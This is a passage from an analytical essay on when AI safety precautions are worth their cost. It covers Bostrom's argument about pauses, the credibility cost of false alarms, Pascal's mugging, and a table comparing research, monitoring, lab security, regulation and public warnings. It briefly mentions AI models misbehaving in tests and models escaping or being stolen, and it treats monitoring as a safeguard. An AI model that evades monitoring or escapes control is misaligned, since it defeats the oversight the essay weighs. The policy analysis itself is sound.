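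Bostrom's argument also applies to only some precautions. At 170,000 deaths a day, a two-week delay in curing all disease would mean about 2.4 million deaths. OpenAI's two-week pause presumably delayed any such cure by far less, since it affected only part of one company's training. An incident-reporting law would probably cause almost no delay. Bostrom says that the models don't support any particular policy, because nobody controls the date and real pauses can go wrong in many ways.

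### When warnings use up trust

A public warning may take little effort to give and could help prevent a large loss. But a false alarm can make people less likely to respond to a later warning, which does more harm when the possible loss is larger.

Suppose that a warning has a 10% chance of being right and a 50% chance of being heeded. If it is right and people heed it, it prevents a loss of L. The warning is worth

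0.1 × 0.5 × L = 0.05L.

Suppose also that there is a 50% chance of a later danger, with the same possible loss, and that people would normally heed a warning about it half the time. The first warning has a 90% chance of being a false alarm. If a false alarm lowers the chance that people heed the later warning by x, the expected cost is

0.9 × 0.5 × x × L = 0.45xL.

The gain and the harm are equal when x is 0.11. If the false alarm reduces the chance of heeding from 50% to below about 39%, a relative fall of more than 22%, keeping quiet would have been better. The size of L doesn't matter, because L appears on both sides.

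The tolerable fall depends mostly on how likely the first warning is to be right:

| Chance that the first warning is right | Fall in later heeding that cancels its value |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 30% | 86% |

If the later danger would do twice as much harm, each tolerable fall is half as large. People who expect AI to become more dangerous over time therefore have more reason to preserve their credibility than people who think the present danger is the worst.

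If the first danger is real and people prevent it, nothing visible happens, so people may also mistake that warning for a false alarm, as some did after the year 2000 computer repairs. Counting these cases too lowers the tolerable fall from 22% to 21%. The calculation leaves out cases where people ignore a warning that then comes true, which would make the next warning more believable.

Nobody has measured how much less people would heed later warnings after a false alarm about AI. Bostrom thinks trust could be lost in two ways. A pause might come too early and seem pointless, so that people refuse to pause again when it would help. Or officials might ignore calls for a pause, and if no catastrophe followed, the people who made the calls would lose influence. He adds that unsuccessful calls could also do some good, for example by making funding for safety research look like a reasonable compromise.

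Something similar can happen inside a company. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct alerts about faulty training tasks as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use too long. It doesn't say whether earlier false positives had made the reviewers less careful, but alerts stop being useful once people learn to dismiss them.

The calculation shouldn't discourage every uncertain warning. A private warning to a regulator, or a public one that states its probability, may lose much less trust than a confident prediction if the event doesn't happen. The calculation is most likely to rule out an emphatic public warning about an event its author thinks is improbable.

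### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Another objection to the asymmetry is that a large enough L can justify anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging, and Bostrom later told a version about Blaise Pascal. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with much more money. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising his offer until even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that he is honest makes the expected gain greater than the contents of the wallet.

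In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, most people think Pascal should keep his wallet, although they disagree about why. Critics of AI precautions see the same trick in arguments that multiply a tiny chance of extinction by all the people who could ever live. If the loss includes trillions of future lives, almost any precaution passes the cost-loss test, and so does its opposite, just as they would if the loss were infinite.

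This objection has much less force when the probability is several per cent. People routinely act on chances of that size or smaller: the Vesuvius calculation put the threshold for evacuating a city at 10%, and homeowners insure against fires that are much less likely than that. Evidence can also change such a probability. If AI systems stopped misbehaving in tests, or if years passed without progress, a careful forecaster would lower a 5% estimate, whereas the mugger can always respond to doubt by promising more. And when the danger is realistic, L doesn't have to be astronomical to justify a precaution. If the loss has a 5% chance of happening and a precaution would prevent a fifth of it, the precaution is worthwhile whenever the loss is more than 100 times the precaution's cost.

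The expected loss is large even without counting future generations. If the disaster in the earlier example, with its 2% chance of happening within five years, would kill all eight billion people alive, a precaution that prevented a tenth of that risk would save 16 million lives on average. At the cautious €800,000 per life from the Vesuvius calculation, the precaution would be worth about €13 trillion, vastly more than anyone spends on AI safety.

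Counting only living people doesn't always favour precaution, though. If the same measure delayed for a year a safe superintelligence that would have ended all death from disease and ageing, the delay could cause tens of millions of deaths, more than the 16 million the measure prevented. The calculation therefore supports measures that cause little delay much more clearly than it supports a long pause of doubtful effectiveness.

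The objection also arises when someone asks what a single contribution achieves. A world effort might lower the risk of disaster by a percentage point, but one donor or researcher among 100,000 would account for a reduction of perhaps one in ten million. That person's position is closer to that of a voter or someone getting vaccinated than to Pascal's, because the small contribution belongs to an effort whose effect others can estimate. The mugger's offer doesn't become more believable when thousands of people accept it. But the comparison works only if there is good reason to think the whole effort reduces the risk, so people who use it still have to defend their value of e.

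### Five kinds of preparation

The relative harm of acting too early or too late differs for each kind of preparation. OpenAI and Anthropic provide some real lead times for monitoring and security, but these show only how long particular companies took under pressure. Defences against the most capable state hackers would probably take years to build. California needed a year to replace its vetoed AI bill, while the EU will have taken more than six years to go from proposing the AI Act to enforcing most of its high-risk duties. The estimates for research and public alarm are rougher.

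| Preparation | Cost if early | Cost if late | Lead time | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Money and careers that could have gone elsewhere; findings about old models go out of date | Nobody knows which safeguards work | Months for a study, often five years or more to train people and build a field | High for funding, lower for careers |
| Monitoring | About 20% extra computing power for the models watched, on OpenAI's estimate | Unnoticed misbehaviour, harm to outsiders and rushed pauses | About a month for OpenAI in an emergency | High, since a company can reduce or stop it |
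| Laboratory security | Slower research, postponed products and tired staff | Stolen or escaped models that nobody can recall | Two to three months for Anthropic's drive, probably years for the strongest defences | Fairly high |
| Binding rules | Compliance costs, lost experiments and rules aimed at the wrong danger | Dangerous products already in wide use, with companies free to ignore voluntary limits | One to six years or more | Low to moderate, because legislators can repeal laws but often don't |
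| Public alarm | Lost credibility and perhaps support for bad measures | Too little political support for other precautions | Days to give a warning, years to earn trust | Low, since a correction rarely restores all the lost trust |

The last column is about undoing the precaution, but the harm the precaution was meant to prevent may be much harder to undo. A laboratory can relax strict security in an afternoon, but if someone steals a model before that security is in place, improving it later won't undo the theft.

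Lead times also depend on who has to act. A company with working monitors may need only a few weeks to apply them to a new set of tests. A government that wants every company to do the same has to pass a law, hire people to check compliance and probably defend the law in court. If it waits until an incident proves that monitoring is necessary, the companies that were already willing may be ready within a month, but the least careful ones could remain unmonitored for years.
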